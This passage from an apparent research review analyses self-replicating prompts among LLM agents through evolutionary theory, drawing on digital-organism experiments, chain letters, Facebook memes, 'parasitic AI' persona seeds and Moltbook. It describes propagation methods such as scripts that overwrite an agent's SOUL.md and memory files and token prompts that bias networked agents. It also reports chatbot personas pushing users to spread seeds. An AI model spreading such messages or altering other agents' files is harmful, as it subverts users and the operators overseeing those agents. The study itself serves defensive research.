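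The transmission number R and the fidelity Q can therefore move in opposite directions as models improve. Suppose an older host takes up a message in 60 per cent of encounters and keeps it working in 67 per cent of copies, while a newer one takes it up in 5 per cent and keeps it working in 98 per cent. Over ten encounters, the older host produces about four working copies and the newer one about half a copy. The newer host's copying error rate is far below the error threshold, but the lineage still dies out because the host rarely takes up the message. These rates are hypothetical, but the pattern matches the models in the study that refused almost everything.

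A network will usually contain both susceptible and immune hosts. If each infected agent would leave five working copies in a fully susceptible network, the message stops growing once more than 80 per cent of the agents it meets are immune. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates the origin of a bad behaviour, its adoption by others and recovery from it. Adoption depends on both how well connected the agents are and how resistant they are. Recovery also lowers the effective value of R. In the chain, once a warned agent persuades a host to drop the message, that host can no longer pass it on.

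How well the messages spread depended on the host agent's situation as well as its model. Agents with an empty SOUL.md caught the messages more easily than those with the default one. A preset personality, such as a pirate's, gave no protection, but a coding task did, mostly because infected agents became absorbed in their project files and forgot to pass the message on. Agents that believed they were talking on a social network trusted each other less.

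To test whether the messages could spread through public posts, the researchers built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and filled it with posts by six agents. A message now had to persuade an agent that read it among other posts, survive in that agent's files and reappear in a new post that could persuade another agent. No message, not even a harmless one, infected an agent at the second hop. Infected agents did post again, but their posts picked up material from the site's other conversations, many of them about consciousness. Persuading the first reader was already difficult, so almost any change made the next post fail. The messages appear to have gone extinct because few agents took them up and copying damaged the ones that got through.

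The attempt that came closest to succeeding used a script, rather than a language model, to copy the message. The script wrote the message directly into the agent's SOUL.md, so the text arrived unchanged. With Gemini 3 Flash, the message got through one hop about 60 per cent of the time, but the method failed with Claude Haiku 4.5 and worked about 5 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4. Exact copying did not help when the host would not run the script. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found about 2,000 posts meant to spread themselves, but no convincing case of a message passing from agent to agent beyond the first hop.

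A warning about requests to spread an idea would not apply to an influence that spreads without one. *Thought Virus* gave one agent in a network of six a prompt with unrelated tokens that biased it towards a particular concept. The bias passed to the other agents through their messages, weakening as it spread but remaining measurable throughout the network. The agents had no text to copy, so selection had no wording to preserve and they had no instruction to refuse.

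## Populations of digital replicators under selection

The agent chains in section seven could not show how much of the improvement over 20 hops came from selection, because hosts rewrote the messages and only about ten agents per hop carried them. Programs that copy themselves inside a closed computer system are easier to study because experimenters can count exact copies, trace which offspring inherit an error, and change only the mutation rate.

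### One error in about 5,400 bytes

In the experiments by Hintze that section one described, the 1,791-byte program that trains each small model is also the text the model learns to reproduce. This text is its genome, and sampling errors are the mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 sampled genomes were exact, so

u ≈ −ln(43/60) / 1,791 ≈ 0.333 / 1,791 ≈ 0.00019

or about one error in 5,400 bytes. Sixty copies are few, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.0001 and 0.0003. That is within the range that section five derived for models copying text on request.

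The errors came in bursts, as when "offspring" became "ox.tering" and four neighbouring bytes changed together. Each burst counts as one error in the formula, so the share of wrong bytes was higher than u, but this does not affect the fidelity.

Every error in this genome was fatal, so only the extinction threshold applied. Each organism had to leave an average of at least 60/43, or about 1.4, offspring. With 20 offspring, the lineage could have sustained a genome of up to ln 20 / 0.00019, or about 16,000 bytes, if the error rate had stayed the same at that length. The copying tests in section five give some reason to doubt that it would.

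### Selection for better copying

This genome copied itself so well that selection had little to improve, so Hintze built a deliberately poor copier. Its model had about 27,000 parameters and learned so slowly that only 5.5 per cent of the genomes sampled from it were exact copies. He also designed the genome so that mutations could change its training settings gradually. It contained 48 comment lines, each with a small sum, and the totals determined settings such as model size and learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model). The program skips any of these lines it cannot read, so a garbled line shifts a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

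Hintze started with 100 organisms and gave each a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the founder's model used 15.6 trillion, and each sampled offspring cost another trillion, so a founder left 24 offspring. The number of exact copies per founder was therefore

RQ = 24 × 0.055 ≈ 1.3

which is just above the extinction threshold of 1. A founder on its own would have left no exact copy about one time in four. The software pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, including those that could not train a working model. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked.

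Two mutations ended this bottleneck. Each deleted a line break, which joined two of the comment lines into one that the program skipped. One made the model slightly wider and let it train for longer, and 12 of its carrier's 21 copies were exact, compared with 2 of the founder's 24. The other raised the learning rate 2.5-fold, after which 21 of 25 copies were exact. By generation 16, average fidelity was 92 per cent, and all 88 working organisms had inherited both mutations. If errors are independent, the average number per copy had fallen about 35-fold, from 2.9 to 0.08.

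In this experiment, the genome influenced its own error rate, and selection lowered that rate. A prompt's closest equivalent is an instruction to copy the text verbatim, which works only as well as the host's training allows. Hintze reports only one such population, so the experiment shows that selection can improve copying that starts out very poor, but not how often it would succeed.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze drew parents in proportion to how little compute they used to train their models, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later. In the terms of section two, the mutant had a very high rate of reproduction and a fidelity of zero.

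### What drifted and what adapted

To see what happens to the rest of a genome, Hintze followed single lineages for several hundred steps. At each step, the software measured some of the parent's offspring and continued with the fittest, even if all of them were worse than the parent.

One genome carried an abridged short story of 2,141 bytes in its comments. Selection acted only on how accurately the lineage copied itself and how little compute it used. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and parts of words, and its meaning drifted steadily from the original. Two deletions shortened it to 1,282 bytes, which reduced the compute needed for later copies. The compute per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the model lost its attention layer, which it did not need to reproduce a fixed text.

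Another genome carried 100 questions with their answers, and its program trained the model to answer them. These facts did not affect fitness either, so selection did not protect them. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines contained errors, or about one line in 1,000 per step. At that rate, half the lines would be damaged after about 700 steps. The model still answered 84 questions correctly, so the errors were neutral in at least 10 of the 26 damaged lines. For example, the line about which sport is played at Wimbledon had lost part of its question but kept its answer.

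The third genome did affect fitness, through a table of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and because of a blind spot between its sensors, it could succeed only by remembering what it had seen. A random table handles about 47 per cent of the test cases, and the best table that doesn't use memory handles 77.5 per cent. The lineage passed that mark within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Hintze ran the same search on the table alone, with an ordinary program making the mutations, and it progressed at about the same speed.

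This lineage adapted quickly because its genome had two error rates. The training program deliberately scrambled some letters of the table in the examples it showed the model, so the model learned to vary the table and copy everything else faithfully. On average, about 4 of the table's 64 letters changed in each offspring, while 16 of 20 offspring were identical to the parent outside the table. By the formula in section two, the error rate was about 0.057 per letter inside the table, almost 900 times the rate of about 0.000065 per byte outside it.

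An error rate that helps a lineage find a solution can be too high for the lineage to keep it. Only about 2 per cent of offspring would have inherited the table with no letter changed. By the formula in section three, about one change in four would have to be neutral for an average of one of the 16 otherwise intact offspring to have a table that still worked perfectly. Hintze reports the lineage only until it first reached a perfect score, so it is not known whether it could have stayed there.

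Even the copying machinery drifted where selection did not act on it. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed for each copy, but resource use did not count towards fitness in this lineage. At step 97, the part of the program that scrambled the table damaged itself and could no longer produce 3 of the 12 possible letters. The ideologies in the agent chains were lost in a similar way, although hosts reworded them with a consistent bias, whereas the errors here were closer to random.

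Hintze also tried a pretrained language model, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B. He fine-tuned it to produce a genome, which sampled text from the parent model and trained a fresh child on that text, with the genome itself repeated at regular intervals. After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the child produced worked, and many were exact copies. After two billion, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. Making one child took about two days on a data-centre processor, so Hintze measured a single generation and ran no population. A host can pass on a prompt in a few seconds, so a prompt's lineage can go through many more generations.

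### Lineages that stopped mutating

In another design, the genome was the model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. The model produced a program that copied these weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as its offspring. A sampling error in the program could harm the organism that produced it, but the offspring inherited only the weights.

The ancestor had 10,761 weights and carried a table that handled half the test cases in the block-catching task. Each additional test case an organism handled correctly raised its expected number of offspring by 20 per cent. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

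| Chance of changing each weight | Average changes per copy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.08 |
| 0.00003 | 0.32 |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 |
| 0.000003 | 0.03 |

On average, scores rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled at every mutation rate. Meanwhile, the share of working organisms fell, and faster at higher rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. In this process, which biologists call mutational meltdown, harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them, as in Muller's ratchet, and the shrinking number of healthy parents speeds up further losses. The design made meltdown likely because the copying code took up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that the weights had to produce, and most mutations that changed the program changed this code.

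At the highest rate, 12 populations survived because they stopped mutating. In all 12, the program had acquired a comment sign in the middle of the line that changes the weights. The computer skips whatever follows the sign, so the program copied the weights exactly. To prevent this, Hintze then gave zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations run under this rule, 20 at each mutation rate, died out, either by meltdown or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

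A lineage that copies itself perfectly has an immediate advantage because mutation breaks none of its offspring. If half of all weight changes break the organism, about 58 per cent of a mutating parent's offspring would work at 1.08 changes per copy. A parent that had stopped mutating would leave 1.7 times as many working offspring, the same advantage as handling three more test cases. A mutating lineage would have to find improvements of that size before the perfect copiers replaced it.

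### Why perfect copying ends evolution

Adaptation needs some copying errors, because exact copies give selection nothing new to choose from, but the error rate must stay below the threshold above which selection can no longer preserve earlier adaptations. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured which error rate in that range produced the fastest adaptation. They used Avida, a platform in which each organism is a list of simple instructions that runs on its own simulated processor, copies itself and competes for space.

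In one experiment, digital populations evolved for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 runs at each rate. An intermediate rate of about 4.6 gave the highest final fitness. When the mutation rate itself could evolve, populations that started below the best rate stayed more than a hundredfold below it, and populations that started above it fell past it. Both groups ended up far less fit than populations held at the best rate.

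Clune and colleagues put organisms with the best mutation rate for long-term adaptation up against otherwise identical organisms that did not mutate. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations, although they could never improve. Harmful mutations reduce the number of offspring immediately, whereas a useful mutation may take a long time to appear. The wait is longest when the population has to cross a fitness valley, passing through worse versions to reach a better one. On simplified landscapes with no valleys, or only narrow ones, mutation rates evolved close to the best value.

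Replicators that copy themselves exactly can still evolve if something other than copying changes them. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a grid with about half a million random 32-byte programs. Their software repeatedly joined two programs in one memory, ran the code and split the result into two programs again, so a program spread only if its code overwrote its partner with a copy of itself. Separately from any copying, each program had a 1 in 64 chance per round of having one byte replaced at random. Programs that calculated an assigned formula correctly got more chances to interact.

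In a control experiment, the software made the copies itself, without errors, while the random replacements continued. These populations solved more than 96 per cent of the quadratic formulas on average, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for populations that had to copy themselves, and between 21 and 31 per cent of the cubic ones, compared with 4 to 7 per cent. Part of the gain came from the programs no longer needing any bytes for copying. By analogy, a prompt that agents copy as a file could still evolve if people or agents edited the file from time to time.

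### Replicators that tolerate errors

A lineage under heavy mutation can adapt by copying more accurately or by becoming more tolerant of mutations. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* reports that experimental populations of poliovirus copied more accurately when researchers treated them with ribavirin. Cicala and colleagues observed increased tolerance of mutations in their digital soup.

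The earliest successful replicators there, called Load–Push, copied two bytes at a time through a chain of paired instructions that filled all 32 bytes. They were later replaced by programs built around LDIR, a single processor instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When the researchers disabled LDIR and similar instructions, a third design emerged that used LDD, an instruction for copying one byte, inside a loop.

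Cicala and colleagues tested how well each design withstood errors. In each round, they replaced one random byte and let the program copy itself. They ran 100 trials each of 1, 4 and 8 rounds, and a trial succeeded if the program could still copy all its bytes at the end. The LDIR version needed 4 bytes for copying, and the LDD version 11. If damage to any of these bytes is fatal and damage to the others is harmless, section three's formula gives the following chances of success.

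| Design | Bytes needed for copying | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDIR | 4 | 88% | 59% | 35% |
| LDD | 11 | 66% | 19% | 3% |
| Load–Push | 32 | below 1% | below 1% | below 1% |

These are estimates, but the measured results ranked the designs in the same order after every number of rounds tested, and the differences were statistically significant. The compact LDIR design has a modest advantage in any one round of the soup. With a 1 in 64 chance of an error per program, about 1.6 per cent of Load–Push programs would break per round, compared with 0.2 per cent of LDIR programs. LDIR replaced Load–Push even when the programs had no formulas to calculate, but the change was faster when they did, because the compact design left room for the code that did the calculation.

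The test checked only whether a program could still copy itself, not whether its other bytes had stayed the same. This resembles the looser rule for counting infections in section seven, under which a message could lose its ideology and still count as spreading. In other respects, the soup differs greatly from a network of agents. A processor executes every program it is given, while a language model may refuse a text or rewrite it, and no single instruction in a prompt works as dependably as LDIR.

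Avida provided the best-known evidence for survival of the flattest, the effect described in section two, in which a sturdy replicator beats a faster one. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the organism that evolved at the lower rate reproduced more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the members of each of these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the faster organism won at low rates, but the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough.

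Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, give a formula for the point at which the advantage switches. A strain grows at rate σQ, its speed of reproduction times the share of its offspring that work. If μ is the average number of mutations per genome and α the fraction of them that do damage, Q is about e^(−αμ). Strain A, which is faster, loses to strain B when

μ > ln(σ_A / σ_B) / (α_A − α_B)

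In the example, strain A reproduces 10 per cent faster than strain B, but 40 per cent of A's mutations do damage, compared with 20 per cent of B's. B wins above 0.48 mutations per genome. The fraction of mutations that do damage, α, cannot differ by more than 1 between strains, so a strain that reproduces ten times as fast can lose only above about 2.3 mutations per genome. In 2 of the 12 Avida pairs, the faster strain was more than ten times as fast, and it still lost at the highest mutation rates.

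The slower strains had become more robust to mutation by evolving at high mutation rates. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that as Avida organisms adapted to a high mutation rate, the share of neutral mutations rose, in many cases to as much as 30 per cent. Wilke and Adami write that the source of these genomes' robustness is not well understood, but they suggest that the information is recoded in a more fault-tolerant form, which can involve redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions.

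The exact switching points are less reliable than the effect. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed that slower organisms win at high mutation rates. But the original experiment had used the same randomly assigned starting conditions for every competition between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new conditions for each competition, the average switching point rose from 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. For one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

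Comas and colleagues also argue that these rates cannot be extrapolated to natural viruses because they exceed the error threshold, which they place at about one mutation per genome. That figure is a rule of thumb, since by the condition in section three, a master that reproduces more than about 7.4 times as fast as its variants can withstand two damaging mutations per genome.

Avida's genomes are short (54 to 272 instructions for the 12 slower or faster competitors that Comas and colleagues list), and their mutations are random. A model's rewording is not random, but the comparison of σQ does not depend on where the errors come from. Suppose that one message recruits six hosts but still works after paraphrase one time in ten, and another recruits three but still works half the time. Each host then leaves 0.6 working copies of the first message and 1.5 of the second, so the less persuasive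 message spreads and the more persuasive one dies out. If the hosts copied both nearly word for word, the more persuasive message would outcompete the other. No published study appears to have run the equivalent of the Avida competition, which would release two harmless messages of this kind in one population of agents and vary how freely the agents reword them.

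## Copying outside the laboratory

Experimenters can set the mutation rate of a digital organism, but not of a chain letter or a social media post. Still, some records of texts that ask readers to pass them on show how the texts changed. A text can evolve only if later copies inherit the changes in earlier ones, so the fact that it spread widely is not enough to show that it evolved.

### Paper chain letters

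*Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) studied 33 versions of one English chain letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The letters averaged about 2,000 characters. They promised luck to readers who sent copies on and threatened the others with disaster, even death.

Nearly all the letters were faded photocopies of typescripts. The researchers infer that recipients photocopied a letter for several generations until it became hard to read, and somebody then retyped it, introducing new errors. Photocopying preserves the wording, as copying a file does, while retyping resembles a model writing a text out. Mixing the two makes a lineage much hardier than retyping alone. If a typist gets one character in 1,000 wrong, a letter of 2,000 characters has a 14 per cent chance of being retyped intact, and the master would need a superiority above 7.4 to survive if people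 retyped it every time. If they retyped it only every tenth generation, average fidelity would be 0.82 per generation and the master would need a superiority of only about 1.22. The real rates are unknown, because nobody can tell how many generations separate any two of the letters.

Bennett and colleagues reconstructed the family tree by compressing the letters in pairs. Two letters that share text take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, and the researchers used this saving to measure how closely the letters were related. In the resulting tree, letters with the same distinctive change nearly always sat on the same branch. In one group, for example, an officer's $70,000 had become $470,000 and the letter had gained a mention of St Jude, and neither change appeared elsewhere. Typists are unlikely to have introduced the same odd sum independently, so this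 is good evidence that copies inherited earlier changes.

Different parts of the letter changed at very different rates. The parts it needed to spread did not change at all, and the misfortunes of people who broke the chain changed somewhat. Unfamiliar names changed most, and the original author has 25 different names across the 33 letters. Bennett and colleagues point out that such names have little meaning to help a reader catch an error. A letter also spreads equally well with any name, so selection would not remove the errors. Selection probably explains why the essential parts stayed the same. Typists must have mistyped the instructions now and then, but letters with ruined instructions would seldom have travelled far enough to reach a collector.

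Some changes came in pairs. In older letters, a general "lost his life" and something happened before "his death". In later ones, "life" had become "wife" and "his death" had become "her death". Either change alone would have made nonsense, so a typist reading for sense may have made both at once. One letter combined details from two separate branches, apparently because somebody had two versions at hand while typing. Bennett and colleagues assume that many other lines died out when too many recipients broke the chain.

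### Copy-and-paste posts on Facebook

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, had far more complete records. They traced 4,087 widely copied texts, which they called memes, through more than 460 million Facebook posts from April 2009 to October 2011. At the start of that period, Facebook lifted a 160-character limit on status updates, which left room for a message and a request to repost it. There was no Share button yet, so users had to copy the text themselves. Most pasted it, although typing errors show that some retyped it.

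To identify the post a user had copied, the researchers chose the most similar text among earlier posts by that user's friends. They defined the mutation rate μ as the proportion of copies that introduced a new edit, so μ = 1 − Q. Choosing the most similar text biases this estimate downward.

Their main example is a post from the American health care debate, which said that nobody should die because they cannot afford treatment. Its mutation rate was 0.11, so 89 per cent of copies were exact. Users copied one version more than 470,000 times. They copied another, which began with "thinks that" so that it would read as a sentence after the user's name, 60,000 times.

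People with a clipboard therefore kept whole-copy fidelity high without any model. Per unit of text the figure is less impressive. The post has 35 words, so section five's formula gives

u ≈ −ln(0.89) / 35 ≈ 0.0033

or one error in 300 words, which is worse than every rate in section five's table for models that were trying to copy exactly. Clipboards don't make errors of this kind, though. Users edited the text on purpose or failed to select all of it, and most of the damage fell at the edges. On average, a four-word sequence in the middle of a meme's most popular version survived in 70 per cent of the other versions. For the first four words the figure was 59 per cent, and for the last four 50 per cent. The health-care post carried its request to repost at the end, where cuts were most likely. Very few memes had mutation rates above 0.5, and those generally asked for changes, for instance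 by telling parents to add their children's birth weights.

Changes passed from copy to copy. Some users altered "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours", and later copies in that branch of the family tree kept the new phrase. In chains of ten or more hops, differences from the founding text also grew with the number of hops.

Selection had only a weak influence on which versions became common. Adamic and colleagues compared the data with a neutral model called the Yule process, in which every post is equally likely to be the source of the next copy and a fraction μ of copies start a new version. When μ is small, the model predicts that the share of versions with exactly y copies is

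1 / [y(y + 1)]

so half the versions have one copy, a sixth have two, and a few have enormous numbers. Of the 123 memes with more than 100,000 versions, 121 fitted a distribution of this shape. The researchers conclude that most edits were neutral. A master with a fidelity of 0.89 needs a superiority above 1.12 to persist, and most of these texts probably had no such advantage. If so, the original wording's share of the copies would fall by 11 per cent each generation, to about 10 per cent after 20, while the meme as a whole went on spreading. In keeping with this, the mutation rate had almost no bearing on how many copies a meme reached, and memes did not settle on one best text.

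Some wordings were copied more than others. For each phrase, the table gives the average number of copies of versions containing it, divided by the average for versions of the same meme without it.

| Phrase in the version | Ratio | Memes in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 | 25 |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 | 25 |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 | 23 |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 | 20 |

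These ratios compare totals built up over many generations, so they overstate the advantage in any one generation. A version that gains 10 per cent more copies per generation is 2.6 times as common after ten generations. The ratios also come from a list of the most successful phrases, which inflates some of them. Versions that had picked up stray text from the Facebook page had about a quarter of the usual number of copies.

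Successful phrases also moved between memes. In 144 memes, some versions said that most readers won't repost the text but a worthy few will. These versions averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for the others. In 102 of the 144 memes, the person who introduced the phrase had used it in another meme or had a friend who had. Like the typist with two chain letters, these users passed on parts of texts as well as whole ones.

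Other changes reached new audiences. The health-care post spread mostly among liberals, while versions that blamed the government for deaths spread mostly among conservatives, and one about people who could not afford beer appealed across the political spectrum. Of the 61,979 users who posted a version on another subject, 93 per cent had a friend who had already posted a health-care version. The variants were partly jokes about the original and depended on people knowing it.

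*Information Evolution in Social Networks* could measure mutation because Facebook did not yet have its Share button, which later let users copy a post exactly with one click. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that users who can share a post have no reason to copy and paste it.

### Shared persona prompts in 2025

In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that they had "awakened" a persona in the chatbot, which talked about spirals, recursion and its own awareness. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found users sharing two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in a fresh conversation. A "spore" is a longer record of a particular persona that lets the persona reappear elsewhere.

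Models wrote much of this material, but people pasted it into Reddit posts, websites and chat groups, and other people pasted it into their own chatbots. A Reddit user quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* complained of being used as "copy and paste bots". CivAI estimates that the persona went on to lead a project, such as spreading seeds, in about 30 per cent of cases.

If users pasted seeds as they had pasted Facebook posts, the wording probably changed little. But neither account compares successive versions of a seed, so neither gives an error rate. Lopez tried a few seeds in ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the expected kind. That tests whether the text still works, but the sample was tiny, and a seed that failed may have been damaged or may have suited only the earlier model.

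Lopez also gave five models a message written mostly in emojis and symbols, a style that personas used for compact messages to one another, and asked what it meant. Several interpreted it as being about cycles and freedom of thought. Kimi K2 interpreted it as notes on protecting human imagination while machines help people think, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. Lopez calls the fidelity "rather poor". A host could therefore copy such symbols exactly without preserving the intended meaning.

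The similarity between personas is weak evidence that one descended from another. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, because users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and suspected theft. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, and their number jumped at the start of April 2025, shortly after OpenAI updated the model. The model's own habits could explain the similarity, as they explained most of the vocabulary in the agent experiments of section seven. To show descent, researchers would need to find a shared accident, such as a misspelling in one seed that reappeared in later ones, like the odd sum of $470,000 in the chain letters.

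*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to these cases, treats the underlying pattern of text as the replicator and the persona as a symptom. It predicts that distinct strains will appear for different routes, such as long private relationships and public posting, and that decorative features like spirals will drift more than requests to spread seeds. According to the essay, personas that still look uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Testing these predictions would require a collection of dated seeds.

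The spread slowed in August 2025. Lopez thinks the likely cause was OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August, although the company brought the model back within days and new cases continued to appear. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums had also been shutting down the posts quickly. Both the retirement and the moderation reduce R, the number of new hosts, whatever the condition of the text.

### Posts and installed files on Moltbook

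Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers its first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote about 129,000 posts and comments. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of these messages, and the most common message appeared 2,623 times. Holtz reports that the seven most common made up 16.1 per cent of the total, but the counts he lists for them add up to only about 7.5 per cent.

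The large number of exact copies does not show that the messages were replicating faithfully. A single program that posts the same sentence 2,000 times produces the same count, and so does a person who runs many accounts. Several of the most repeated messages were advertisements, at least two of them for the same cryptocurrency. A duplicate is evidence of transmission only if the second agent read and copied the first one's message, and the data do not record what agents read.

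Holtz also concludes that agents copied these templates word for word instead of adapting them. He sampled pairs of distinct messages and found that only 0.20 per cent were more than half alike in the words they shared. This is a weak test, because two random messages rarely come from the same template. If 3,800 of the roughly 85,000 distinct messages had been reworded versions of a single template, about 0.2 per cent of random pairs would have matched, so the result is compatible with thousands of adapted copies.

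A copied prompt had few chances to be copied again on the site. About 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply from another agent, and the longest chain of replies was five deep. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the site as closer to a broadcast forum than a social network. Other research, summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), found that nearly all active agents became connected within a day but seldom answered one another.

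Papadopoulos and colleagues searched data up to 18 March 2026 for self-spreading posts, in what they call a rough analysis. They first removed posts about a token that spammers were promoting, which cut the collection from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. A keyword search left about 35,000 candidates, and a language model picked out the roughly 2,000 posts mentioned in section seven, which came from about 400 accounts. The researchers then looked for related posts that shared links, ten-word sequences or general meaning.

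The largest cluster urged agents to post in a particular forum and to add the invitation to everything they wrote afterwards. Seven accounts, posting in step, produced most of the cluster. Some other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did. If the invitation had been passing from agent to agent, it should have continued to spread without the seven. The researchers conclude that it spread one hop at most.

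A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to lasting on its own. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting a little longer after that agent slowed down. Its posts included an installation command that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory files with prepared versions. Software did the copying, so the text should have arrived intact, yet fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents. The installed files apparently did not prompt the agents that received them to recruit others. Some of the spread may also have come from people who had heard of the religion elsewhere and told their agents about it.

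### Logs that would show copying errors

No study appears to have measured copying error in a deployed agent network. The Facebook study used nearly the method needed, but relied on friendships and dates to guess each post's parent. Researchers could identify parents more reliably on a site like Moltbook, because agents fetch posts through a programming interface and the site's servers could record which posts each agent received and when.

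The rest of the evidence would have to come from the people who run the agents. They would need to keep each version of an agent's memory and instruction files, its outgoing messages, and the name and settings of the model. They would also have to record whether the model wrote out the text, a script copied it or a person pasted it in, since a high share of exact copies means something different in each case. Researchers could then match each copy to a text the agent had actually read and count the exact ones. If 89 of 100 copies were exact, the standard error of that share would be about 3 percentage points. Counting the agents that read the text but passed nothing on would show how often hosts refuse or ignore it. Tracking the descendants of altered copies would show whether changes persist and whether they help the text spread.

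Such logs would contain users' private data. For a first estimate, operators could release a hash of each text, a short code computed from the text that is almost never the same for two different texts. Matching hashes would identify exact copies without revealing their content. Hashes would not show how large a change was or whether the altered text still worked, so researchers would also need the wording of at least a sample of altered copies.
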